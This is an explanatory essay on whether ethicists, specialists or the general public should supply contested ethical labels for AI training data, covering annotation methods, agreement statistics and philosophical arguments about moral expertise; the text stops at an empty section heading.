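# Experts or the public as the authority on contested ethical labels

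## What contested ethical labels are and who supplies them

AI developers train and test their systems on labels, which are short judgments that people attach to text, images or other data. Many labels record plain facts, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. A *contested ethical label* is one on which informed people disagree because assigning it requires a moral judgment, such as whether a post is hateful or whether a chatbot gave someone the right advice. Developers still have to put an answer in the dataset. It could come from experts, meaning people with some relevant training, or from the public, meaning whoever a company can hire online or a pollster can sample.

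Whether to prefer experts or the public depends partly on who is more likely to be right and partly on who is entitled to decide. Knowing how a label is produced makes it easier to keep these two questions separate.

### How a label is made

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had done it. They describe four stages: designing the task, choosing *raters* (the people who assign the labels or scores) and collecting their answers, checking quality, and settling on a final label.

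Take an invented item. A 29-year-old tells a chatbot that her mother belittles her on every call, and asks whether she should cut her mother off. There are two candidate replies. The first tells her that she owes nobody a relationship that hurts her and should feel free to end contact. The second asks what has happened, sets out some options short of a complete break, and leaves the decision to her. (The situation is common enough. In a 2025 YouGov poll of 4,395 American adults, 16% said they were estranged from a parent.)

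Each rater sees the message, the replies and an instruction, which might ask which reply is better, whether the first one is harmful, or whether it breaks a company's policy. Several raters answer separately, and on an item like this they will often differ. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) includes a similar real case in which two raters compared chatbot replies to a parent whose adult daughter had distanced herself. One reply reminded the parent that adults have the right to make choices about their own lives, and the other was gentler. The first rater thought the gentler reply sounded more like a therapist. The second doubted that gentleness was the right way to start, given how little anyone knew about the family. The first rater was judging the reply's manner and the second its benefit, but their votes alone would not show this difference.

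The developer then needs a rule for combining the raters' answers. Two common rules are to take the majority or the median. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) used the majority when raters had picked a category and the median when they had placed an act on a five-point scale from grave wrong to exceptional virtue. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters score each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They then averaged the three scores closest to one another and rounded the result.

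If five raters give the two replies about the mother scores of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the three closest scores are 2, 2 and 1. Their average is about 1.7, so the final label is 2, meaning the second reply is better. This label does not reflect the two raters who preferred the first reply. If there were only three raters, with scores of 2, 1 and −2, the procedure would discard the item because the scores lie more than two points apart, on the grounds that such a spread suggests an overly subjective task or a rater who missed something. This is a sensible way to clean up data about programming, but it removes the disagreement from data about contested ethical questions.

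Developers use the surviving labels to train and test models. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, into four steps: raters rank outputs, then the developer combines the rankings, uses them to train a "reward model" that can score any possible reply, and adjusts the chatbot until its replies score higher. A few people's verdict on one mother and daughter can therefore affect how the chatbot handles a great many families. The reward model outputs only a number. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, shows a score of 1.226 beside a reply that gives a divorcing father concrete advice about his upset child and adds that he knows her best. In testing, developers use labels as an answer key to mark a finished model.

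AI models now do some of the ranking. In constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a model applies them. Human judgment then enters through the principles, so the question becomes whose judgment they should reflect.

### Six kinds of rater

Developers rely heavily on *crowdworkers*, raters hired through an online task platform who have no special training and are not meant to represent a population. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection and safety evaluation among the tasks the company gives crowdworkers. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful election posts, crowdworkers' demographics measurably influenced how they applied five content labels.

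A *representative sample* is a set of raters whose make-up matches a defined population, as in a good opinion poll. People can easily confuse it with a diverse sample. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to rate AI-generated images, in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. This design is good for comparing groups, but the average rating does not represent the view of any country's public, because no country divides evenly into those 30 groups.

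*Policy-trained raters* have learned to apply an organisation's written rules. The images in that study came from an earlier collection in which five such raters had judged each one. *Domain specialists* have professional knowledge of the item's subject. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes work with over 90 physicians on rubrics (written lists of weighted criteria) for scoring conversations. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child safety experts compared chatbot replies to messages such as one from a 14-year-old looking for a present for a boyfriend's 33rd birthday. *Ethicists* have advanced academic training in moral philosophy or bioethics.

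The last kind of rater has first-hand experience of what the item describes. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. For the question about the mother, estranged parents and estranged children both have first-hand experience, so a developer who wants such raters still has to decide which of them to ask. People estranged from a parent most often told YouGov that the reason was manipulative behaviour (34%) or abuse (34%), while parents estranged from a child most often named lies or betrayal (24%), conflicting values or lifestyle (21%) and the fallout from divorce (20%).

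Published studies use the word "expert" loosely. The "expert" raters in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) are people following prescribed guidelines. The "domain experts" in *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of harmful YouTube videos, were ten students majoring in communication and digital media. When a study reports a gap between experts and crowdworkers, the reason may be that the experts had guidelines to follow and the crowdworkers did not.

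Developers may require credentials for technical questions but not for ethical ones. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering work experience for code. A question about cutting off contact with one's mother would have gone to the general pool, which had no such requirement.

### What a label can report

Suppose the raters mark the first reply, which encourages the break, as harmful. They could be reporting what is morally right, what a written rule implies, or what some population thinks.

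If the label is supposed to report what is morally right, the best rater is whoever judges moral questions best. Philosophers dispute whether training makes anyone better at that, but knowing the facts should help either way. An article in Scientific American points out that adult children with mental illness sometimes cut off well-meaning parents, and that a controlling partner can turn someone against a parent they were once close to. A family therapist would probably think of these possibilities sooner than a crowdworker on a deadline, and might worry more about a reply that endorses a break on the basis of one message. But knowing the possible causes does not settle how much a grown daughter owes her mother.

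A label that reports what a rule implies needs a different rater, ideally one trained on the policy. OpenAI has published a rule close to this case. When a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should not give an answer and should help the user think it through. The company describes this as its approach to "high-stakes personal decisions", which presumably include decisions about mothers. If so, the first reply breaks the rule and the second follows it. A rater can see that even if they think the rule is too timid, but an ethicist who kept overriding the rule would be a poor choice for this task.

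The best source for what a population thinks is a representative sample of that population. CBS News' *More than half of Americans have had a falling out* reports a 2021 survey that asked 2,037 American adults about the principle behind the case, whether being true to yourself matters more than maintaining family ties. Among people who had been through a serious falling out with a close relative, 63% put being true to yourself first. Among those who had not, 48% did and 52% chose the family, so the majority answer depends on which group is asked. Neither majority is wrong, provided the developer has said whose opinion it wanted. An ethicist in such a sample would add only one more answer, probably an unusual one.

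Instructions to raters often don't specify whose standards to apply. Coyne discusses OpenAI's guidance for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. The guidance told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious rater could take that as a question about company policy, community standards or their own convictions. If different raters take it differently, the dataset mixes answers to different questions, and no rule for combining the answers can separate them afterwards.

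### Measuring agreement

*Inter-rater agreement* is how far raters give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they match, but two raters who hardly ever use a label will match most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two raters. Say that two people each mark the same 100 replies as harmful or not harmful:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: not harmful |
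|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Rater A: not harmful | 5 | 85 |

They match on 90 replies, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each marks 10% of replies as harmful. If they did so at random, they would both say "harmful" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both say "not harmful" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes chance agreement 0.82. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

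κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the two raters had each labeled half the replies harmful and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. If rater B changes one "not harmful" to "harmful" to match rater A, kappa in the table rises from 0.44 to 0.52.

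*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern in four real sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Raters matched more than 85% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.45. Alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, for scales as well as categories, and when some labels are missing. Fleiss' kappa also corrects for chance when there are more than two raters. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters and random error.

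### Why agreement does not show that labels are correct

Measurement theory separates *reliability*, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from *validity*, which is whether it is correct. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but not valid. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability. Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can agree and all be mistaken if they misunderstand the concept in the same way, share a flawed assumption, or resolve an ambiguous instruction identically. Several of the researchers they interviewed knew this but calculated agreement anyway, because outsiders would not otherwise accept their labels as valid.

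A developer can also manufacture agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they attribute partly to strict recruitment and partly to filtering out stray scores and disputed items. Röttger and colleagues had separate groups label the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 among people giving their personal view and 0.78 among people applying detailed guidelines. The guidelines made the second group consistent, but that consistency does not show that the guidelines defined hate speech correctly.

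People who agree on a moral verdict may still disagree about the reasons for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on 500 short moral scenarios, with three raters per scenario from a pool of five. The raters agreed on the label 88% of the time. When they judged an everyday action wrong and had to pick the principles that made it wrong, such as harm or promise-breaking, the average overlap between their choices was only 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study also scored AI models against the majority label, and the best ones matched it on nearly 89% of items. The paper uses that label "as a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth", and notes that the raters share a broadly Central European background. This caution seems right, because the score measures only how often a model matches the majority of a small panel.

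Low agreement also needs careful interpretation. Rastogi and colleagues found an agreement of only 0.24 among their 637 raters, but they had set out to capture differences in how people see harm, so the low figure is a result rather than a sign of failure. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of problems with labels, and each could affect the question about the mother. A tired rater may ignore the instructions (error), the instructions may not say what counts as harmful (ambiguity), and the message may not reveal enough about what the mother did (impossibility). Raters may differ over what children owe their parents (subjectivity), or a crowdworker may have let a chatbot answer when the developer wanted a human opinion (identity). Only the difference over what children owe their parents is a moral disagreement. Better instructions or more information would reduce some of the other problems,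 and asking the same rater again a few weeks later would help distinguish a settled conviction from a guess. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language processing.

How much agreement to look for among raters also depends on what the label is meant to record. As Coyne argues, agreement is a reasonable check when raters are identifying a fact or applying somebody's policy, but not when they represent a divided public. A poll of that public may be accurate even if it finds a 52–48 split.

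### Two senses of authority

An authority on a question is someone more likely than others to answer it correctly, as a psychiatrist is on delusions. Authority can also mean the right to decide, which a jury has over a verdict even when a law professor would have judged the case better. The right to decide for others is usually called *legitimacy*.

Coyne applies the distinction to raters. A rater who supplies evidence gives the developer a reason to believe something, such as that the first reply would harm the daughter, and that reason is only as good as the rater's judgment. A rater with authority in the second sense gives the developer a reason to act because of who the rater is. Coyne thinks no lone crowdworker has that authority, but a randomly chosen, representative group might if the developer has agreed to be bound by it. The same group can give both kinds of reason. For example,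 people may have reason to obey juries both because juries tend to get things right and because of how courts select them.

Companies often want labels that reflect their own judgment rather than that of experts or the public. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they generally screened out raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne calls this *extension*, meaning that the raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. The arrangement is coherent and rightly leaves responsibility with the company. But a company that uses it misleads the public if it says that independent experts, or the public itself, made the judgments.

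Coyne holds that the right arrangement for a label depends on what could make an answer correct. The right dose of a drug does not depend on anyone's opinion, so the developer should look for knowledge. Offensiveness depends on what a community finds offensive, so the developer should consult the community. When reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne considers it a mistake to treat raters as sources of evidence. The remaining options are the designers' own preferences or a body entitled to choose. People dispute whether the daughter's question is like the drug dose or like these unsettled cases. Someone who believes that it has a right answer, and that training helps people find it, has a reason to ask an ethicist, but that reason does not entitle the ethicist to choose the answer for everyone who uses the chatbot.

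## Whether anyone can be an expert on moral questions

A developer who sends the question about the mother to an ethicist, hoping for a more accurate label, relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Some answers to moral questions are better than others.
2. Training makes people better at finding them.
3. Outsiders can tell who has this ability.
4. Outsiders should give those people's answers extra weight.

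The argument can fail at any of these points. For instance, there could be better answers that training doesn't help people find, or real experts whom nobody can identify.

### Analysing, judging and acting well

"Moral expertise" can mean skill at analysing a moral problem, at judging it correctly, or at acting well. Someone good at analysis would notice that the reply encouraging the break rests on the general claim that nobody owes anything to a relationship that hurts them, and might ask whether that claim also lets a parent walk away from a difficult teenager. Someone with good judgment would pick the better reply. Someone who acts well would treat their own relatives decently, perhaps without being able to explain how.

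Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, separates analysis from judgment using the distinction between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A *weak* moral expert knows several moral theories that might be correct and can reliably work out what each implies. A *strong* moral expert knows which theory is correct and so reaches true conclusions. Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers are well placed to be weak experts, but sees no reason why they would be more likely than political scientists or literary critics to hold the correct theory.

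Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce argue in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* that people who judge moral questions well and people who behave well can be very different people, and that neither group has a better claim to be called experts. Psychologists have studied whether ethicists behave better than other people, but a rater only has to judge.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that knowing right from wrong was not really knowledge, because it involves caring about the difference, which people can stop doing without forgetting what the difference is. He concluded that an honest man is not "even a bit of an expert at anything". Peter Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972), the best-known defence of moral expertise, answers that honesty is simple only until it conflicts with something else. For example, someone overpaid by a wealthy man might have to choose between telling him and giving the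 extra money to famine relief. Caring about doing right does not settle which choice is right, and many well-meaning people have been badly misguided.

A developer buying labels needs good judgment. Much of the case for ethicists supports only their skill at analysis.

### Whether some answers are better than others

In the middle of the twentieth century, many leading moral philosophers thought their subject offered no guidance. Singer (2015) discusses some of them in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*. A. J. Ayer held in 1949 that moral judgments express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. In his view, moral philosophy could study what people are doing when they make such judgments, but it was neutral about how anyone should behave. C. D. Broad had written in 1940 that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong.

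In *Moral Experts*, Singer grants that there could be no experts if anyone's moral views were as good as anyone else's. He replies that few philosophers held so crude a view, and that even the theory of C. L. Stevenson, who took moral language to express attitudes, did not imply it. In *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, Elster (2023) says the argument for moral expertise needs only the assumptions that moral claims can be mistaken and that some are sounder than others. Elster adds that people who argue about policy typically think they are discussing what is actually right. This shows only what they assume, and they could be wrong. But a developer who pays for labels has made the same assumption, since a developer who thought all labels equally good could assign them at random instead.

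Some answers to a moral question can be better than others without any one answer being best. A rater who misreads the message and takes the daughter for a young child gives a worse answer than one who reads it properly. But both replies to the daughter might be defensible. An ethicist could then rule out a reply that mocked her and still have no better grounds than anyone else for ranking the other two, which is what developers often ask raters to do.

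### Whether training helps

Singer argues for moral expertise on the grounds that moral questions take a lot of work to answer. Someone wondering whether to eat meat needs to know how far animals can suffer, how farms rear and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and whether giving up meat would leave the world with more food or less. They also have to decide which facts matter, combine them with a basic moral position, and allow for the chance that their taste for meat is distorting the result. *Moral Experts* concludes that a person who knows moral concepts and arguments and has ample time should reach a soundly based answer more often than someone who has neither.

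Some of these advantages are not particular to ethicists. A crowdworker paid for an hour per item would have more time than an ethicist with 300 replies to label by Friday. Mintz-Woo denies that time is part of expertise at all, since an expert chess player analyses a position faster than a novice. A family therapist probably has more information than an ethicist. What ethicists themselves contribute is familiarity with moral concepts and arguments.

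Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, defends the value of that contribution by comparing moral philosophers to people's future selves, whose superiority nobody resents. Before an important moral decision, people look up facts, compare similar cases, ask whether self-interest is swaying them and talk to friends. They do this because they expect it to make them more reliable, so their future selves are sometimes their superiors on a moral question. Moral philosophers do the same things for longer, and they also have a literature to draw on and trained critics to answer. To show that their advantage is more than factual knowledge, Lohmar imagines an average person who already knows as much about charities as any philosopher. The person then gets more time to think about how much she ought to give, then access to what others have written on the question, and finally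 philosophers to argue with. At each step she becomes less likely to have missed something.

This is persuasive about things people miss, but less so about how to weigh considerations that everyone already has in view. In *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) report a similar argument by the philosopher Cowley, who says that the main arguments for and against euthanasia are well known and that a philosopher who judges one to outweigh another is relying on intuition like everyone else. The daughter's question looks similar, since people don't need philosophical training to see that her wellbeing matters and that her mother may have some claim on her.

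Philosophers disagree about whether their training improves the intuitions themselves. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, answers Ryberg's doubts partly by arguing that philosophers get enough feedback to improve. In the experiments described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, moral philosophers and lay people gave fairly similar verdicts on cases. Lohmar compares one philosopher with one average person, but a developer usually chooses between one ethicist and the majority of several crowdworkers. A majority can be more reliable than its members when their errors do not come from a common source.

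David Archard objects on different grounds. He defines expertise as a command of knowledge that other people lack. But moral philosophers base their theories on common-sense morality, the maxims that ordinary people know and live by. A theory that approved of torturing children for fun would be suspect for that reason alone, and anyone could see why. Archard argues that if everyone knows the foundations of moral theories, philosophers cannot claim special knowledge of what is right.

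One reply is that people who share the same premises may not be equally good at drawing conclusions from them, just as chess players who all know the rules differ in skill. Singer points out that most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet do not condemn those who fail to save a distant child at a comparable cost. Ordinary people held both beliefs long before Singer argued that the two conflict. Priaulx and colleagues also reject the idea that expertise must be exclusive. They think many people can be experts in moral judgment, with philosophers as specialists in certain skills, such as analysing arguments.

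But as Singer acknowledges, people who discover a conflict between their beliefs can still choose which to give up. Someone can escape the argument about the pond by deciding that it is fine to let the child drown. Hardly anyone will, because of the kind of ordinary conviction on which, according to Archard, philosophers have no advantage. Archard's objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that philosophers analyse well, but considerably more to weaken the claim that they judge better. Archard concedes that they are experts "in a limited sense" and would like them to coach other people in moral reasoning. Priaulx and colleagues see little substantive difference between this position and Singer's.

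### The credentials problem

Even if some ethicists judge moral questions better than other people, a developer still has to identify them. Checking whether an adviser's moral advice is correct requires knowing the correct answers, and anyone who knew those would not need the adviser. Michael Cholbi calls this the *credentials problem* and thinks it cannot be solved. LaBarge raised a similar worry, that moral experts may exist but ordinary people cannot identify them because ordinary people cannot know the relevant truths.

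Sarah McGrath compares moral experts with weather forecasters, in an example that Elster retells. If two forecasters disagree about tomorrow's rain, anyone can look up how often each has been right. This takes no knowledge of meteorology, because everybody can see rain. Nothing comparable will show whether the daughter was right to cut off her mother. She may be happier a year later, but people also disagree about whether her happiness settles the question.

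Other familiar signs of expertise don't reliably identify moral experts either. Bina and colleagues argue that qualifications, reputation and agreement among peers all presuppose some accepted way of measuring reliability, and that people have at various times treated priests, gurus, elders and shamans as moral experts. Singer notes that philosophy teachers do not grade essays by whether they agree with them. A philosophy degree is therefore evidence of skill in argument, which is narrower than good moral judgment. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral expertise partly consists in knowing the correct or best moral theory. To recognize a moral expert, an outsider would then need some idea of which theory that is.

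Elster discusses several replies, including one from David Enoch. He suggests that people can check which would-be experts agree with them on questions they have had time to think through, then trust those experts on questions they have no time for. AI companies already do something similar. OpenAI, for example, screened raters for InstructGPT by how often they agreed with its researchers. This method finds good judges if the researchers' own answers were right, but otherwise it selects people who make the same mistakes. Agreement on cases where the researchers feel sure also does not show that a rater is any better than they are on the hard ones, where they would want an expert.

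Alvin Goldman suggests looking at how well candidates argue and at their interests and biases. Schaefer and Savulescu, whose account Bina and colleagues describe, list six capacities of a reliable moral judge: logical consistency, a grasp of moral concepts, factual knowledge, willingness to revise one's opinions, empathy and avoidance of bias. A developer can test for several of these without knowing any moral answers. It could show a candidate the daughter's message, then show it again some weeks later with the mother changed to a father. A candidate who changed the verdict and could not explain why would fail. This seems the most useful reply for hiring raters, but two candidates could pass every such test and still disagree about the daughter, since neither consistency nor factual knowledge determines how much a parent's claim should count.

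Elster also observes that track records can mislead in technical fields. If unemployment falls after a government adopts an expert's policy, something else may have caused the fall. But an economist's prediction can at least turn out wrong in a way that non-economists can see.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes *MedEthEx*, an early AI system that learned to advise doctors from the verdicts of one professional medical ethicist. For scenarios such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist scored each possible response on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and marked the response that was right overall. The system then searched for a rule that reproduced all these verdicts. Because it needed one definite answer per case, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Its advice predicted what the chosen ethicist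 would say, so it depended largely on which ethicist the developers chose.

### What philosophers think of their own expertise

If outsiders cannot identify moral experts, perhaps philosophers can say whether their profession has any. Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan asked 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries for *An empirical perspective on moral expertise* (2022). The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it, but they disagreed about what it consists of. According to Bina and colleagues, almost 40% credited philosophers with superior analytical skills only, while almost 50% thought they had both those skills and better knowledge of what is right in particular situations. Skill at analysis therefore had much more support than good judgment, which is the ability a developer most needs.

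Even unanimous agreement among philosophers that they have moral expertise would be weak evidence that they do. Philosophers gain standing and paid work if the public believes in their expertise. They also have to use their moral judgment to assess that same judgment, so they might well not notice if it were faulty. Most astrologers would presumably express confidence in astrological training too. The large sample helps little, because it reduces random error but not any bias the respondents share. In medicine, people can check doctors' expertise without relying on doctors' opinions of themselves, by seeing whether patients recover.

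Doubts about moral expertise may be just as poorly founded. A 2023 follow-up by Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, *Liberal-democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise*, found more scepticism among philosophers in societies with stronger support for liberal-democratic values. They suggest that this may be due to motivated reasoning, in which philosophers who dislike the idea of rule by experts conclude that there are no experts. As they point out, that conclusion does not follow, because the objection concerns only whether such rule would be legitimate.

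Philosophers who have served as ethics advisers can be more modest. Those interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees* did not consider themselves ethics experts, a term they seemed to take to mean people who know right from wrong better than others do. They broadly agreed that their background gave them something to contribute. This is close to what the 40% said in the survey, and these philosophers had more to gain by claiming greater expertise.

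### What readers think of an ethicist's advice

Another way to avoid the credentials problem would be to show people an expert's advice and let them judge it. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) did this with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times magazine. They compared his answers to 50 dilemmas with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. The 900 judges, recruited online, rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The Decoder reports that nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly. In a companion study, people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those written by ordinary people, though by small margins.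 The researchers wrote that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

The ratings do not establish that GPT-4o gave better advice than Appiah, because readers may have failed to see that his was better. The ratings would be the same in either case, and the researchers had no list of correct answers to check the advice against. They measured perceived expertise, meaning how good the advice seemed to people whose own ability to recognise good moral advice is in doubt. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a rater reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. He called it wrongheaded to assume that the average crowdworker's casual judgment is more reliable than Appiah's.

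Another reason to expect the model to do well is that training on human feedback rewards replies that people rate highly, whether or not the advice is good.

Other experiments show that moral advice can be persuasive without being correct. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one life to save five, it argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others, although only the wording of the question had changed. The researchers then gave the advice to American participants and found that it shifted judgments among the 767 they analysed, all of whom had correctly identified both the advice and its source. If the question has a correct answer, the advice moved some of these people away from it.

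Style probably matters too. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing their source. They rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by university undergraduates. A later reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the model's writing style.

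Recruiting better-qualified readers is an obvious remedy, and Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried it. They used 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column, all published after the release of the model they tested, GPT-4. (They note that some of the columns in Dillion and colleagues' study may have been in GPT-4o's training data.) They also gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would matter less. Readers who rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale, without knowing the source, found the two about equally useful. Other readers saw both answers and chose the more useful one:

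| Readers | Share of choices favouring GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% |
| Experts in ethics | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| All readers | 57% |

Only the results for the online group and for all readers together were statistically significant. Just 11 experts made these choices, so their figure is compatible with a clear preference in either direction. A larger panel would narrow the range, but somebody would still have to decide that its members are good judges of moral advice, as somebody did for the academics, pastors and rabbi on this one. Using experts to check an expert assumes that we already know who qualifies as one.

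The same researchers found that an author's name, as well as the text, can influence readers. In a larger experiment, people chose Appiah's advice 53.2% of the time when they knew which answer was his and 46.3% of the time when they did not, although the answers were identical. Readers who know an expert's reputation may give it some weight, sensibly or not, while other readers can judge only the prose.

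### Whether to defer to an expert

Even if people found a moral expert, they would still have to decide what to do with the expert's answer. Alison Hills, as Elster explains, distinguishes two options. People can treat the answer as advice and accept it only if the reasons behind it convince them, or they can believe it because the expert said so, which is *moral deference*. Hills thinks adults normally have strong reasons not to defer. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) considers several explanations of what might be wrong with deferring. There may be no moral knowledge, or no way of passing it on by word of mouth. Deferring may also damage people's character, or they may have reason to seek *moral understanding* and use it to reach their own judgments. A daughter who visits her mother in hospital only because an ethicist told her to may have done the right thing without grasping why it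 is right.

Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about deference but defends it. *Moral Deference* argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If an expert is more likely to be right, insisting on one's own judgment raises that risk, and the mistake may harm someone else. Deferring is therefore sometimes required, and even admirable. Enoch traces the fishiness to the emotions that normally go with moral judgment. People usually feel these in response to particular things, such as a mother's loneliness, whereas someone who defers may respond only to the fact that neglecting her would be wrong.

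Enoch's argument suits developers better than Hills's does. A company choosing labels is not trying to become wise, and its errors mostly harm the people who use its chatbot. Hills's concern applies more to those users. A daughter who does whatever the chatbot tells her has deferred to raters she knows nothing about, while the reply that sets out options and lets her decide gives her a chance to understand the decision. But a duty to reduce risk supports deferring to ethicists only if there is reason to believe they are more reliable, so Enoch's argument is only as strong as the answer to the credentials problem.

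Labels also make deference hard to avoid. A score of 2 comes without reasons, so a developer who uses it is taking the rater's word. Ethicists who explained their scores would become advisers, but only if somebody at the company read the explanations, which is unlikely for a dataset of 40,000 comparisons. Elster adds that some moral arguments may be too complex for non-experts to assess, in which case they must either defer or do without the advice. The daughter's question seems unlikely to be that complex.

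### If there are no moral facts

*Rossian Deontology and the Possibility of Moral Expertise* describes a tension in people's reluctance to defer to others on moral questions. If moral truths are knowable, other people may know some that you don't, and it would be wise to listen to them. If it is always reasonable to refuse, perhaps there is nothing to know. Some philosophers think there are no moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that *error theorists* conclude that moral statements are false, while *non-cognitivists*, such as Ayer, believe that such statements are not attempts to describe facts. Parts of the argument for deferring to ethicists still hold on either view, but their meaning changes.

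If there is no truth about right and wrong, calling one answer better than another can still mean that it is better informed or more consistent, or that it fits a standard somebody has adopted. Someone who calls a reply harmful would then be expressing disapproval of it or reporting that it breaks the standard.

Training, likewise, can remove contradictions and mistakes about ordinary facts, but it can't bring anyone closer to moral truth, because there is none. Bertrand Russell, who held from 1913 that moral judgments are neither true nor false, allowed for this limited kind of expertise. Singer explains that once someone has chosen an end, such as maximising happiness, whether capital punishment serves that end is a scientific question. An ethicist could do the same for the daughter by working out what follows if her peace of mind matters most, or if family ties do.

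The credentials problem becomes much easier, since outsiders can check for contradictions and factual errors, and there is no hidden moral answer for them to miss. But choosing among experts becomes a problem, because two ethicists with different basic attitudes could both reason perfectly and still label the same reply in opposite ways. A developer could choose between them only by consulting its own attitudes or someone else's.

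An expert's advice would then deserve extra weight only if it were conditional, of the form "if this is what you care about, here is what to do". Enoch's duty to avoid wrongdoing could not justify giving extra weight to any other moral advice, because there would be no fact about wrongdoing for the expert to know. Russell published plenty of moral opinions but did not count them as philosophy. He meant them to rouse certain desires in his readers, which he called "preaching".

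## How ethicists' judgments of cases compare with lay people's

An outsider can check whether a rater's moral judgments contradict one another without knowing which are right. Philosophers and psychologists have run such checks on professional ethicists, mainly because of a dispute about method. Moral philosophers often test a theory against their *intuitions*, meaning their immediate verdicts on invented cases. From the early 2000s, experiments showed that irrelevant factors, such as what people had read just beforehand, could change those verdicts. But nearly all the participants lacked philosophical training, and some philosophers replied that trained people would be harder to sway. Philosophers call this the *expertise defence*. Rini mentions one argument for it in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, which is that nobody distrusts mathematicians just because ordinary people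 have poor intuitions about infinite series.

If the defence is right, developers have a reason to prefer ethicists as raters. According to Tobia et al., the defence requires that philosophers' moral intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors.

### Testing judgment without an answer key

Suppose a developer randomly divides 2,000 raters into two groups and asks whether the reply encouraging the daughter to break off contact is harmful. Of the group that reads that reply first, 60% call it harmful, compared with 80% of the group that reads it after the gentler reply. Because the groups were random, roughly 20% or more of the raters would have answered differently in the other order. If the reply has a correct label, each of those raters gets it wrong in one of the two orders, so the developer can detect errors without knowing which label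 is correct.

Researchers can use the same method to compare ethicists with lay people. If training protects moral judgment, ethicists' verdicts should move less.

### Order effects and the problem of familiar cases

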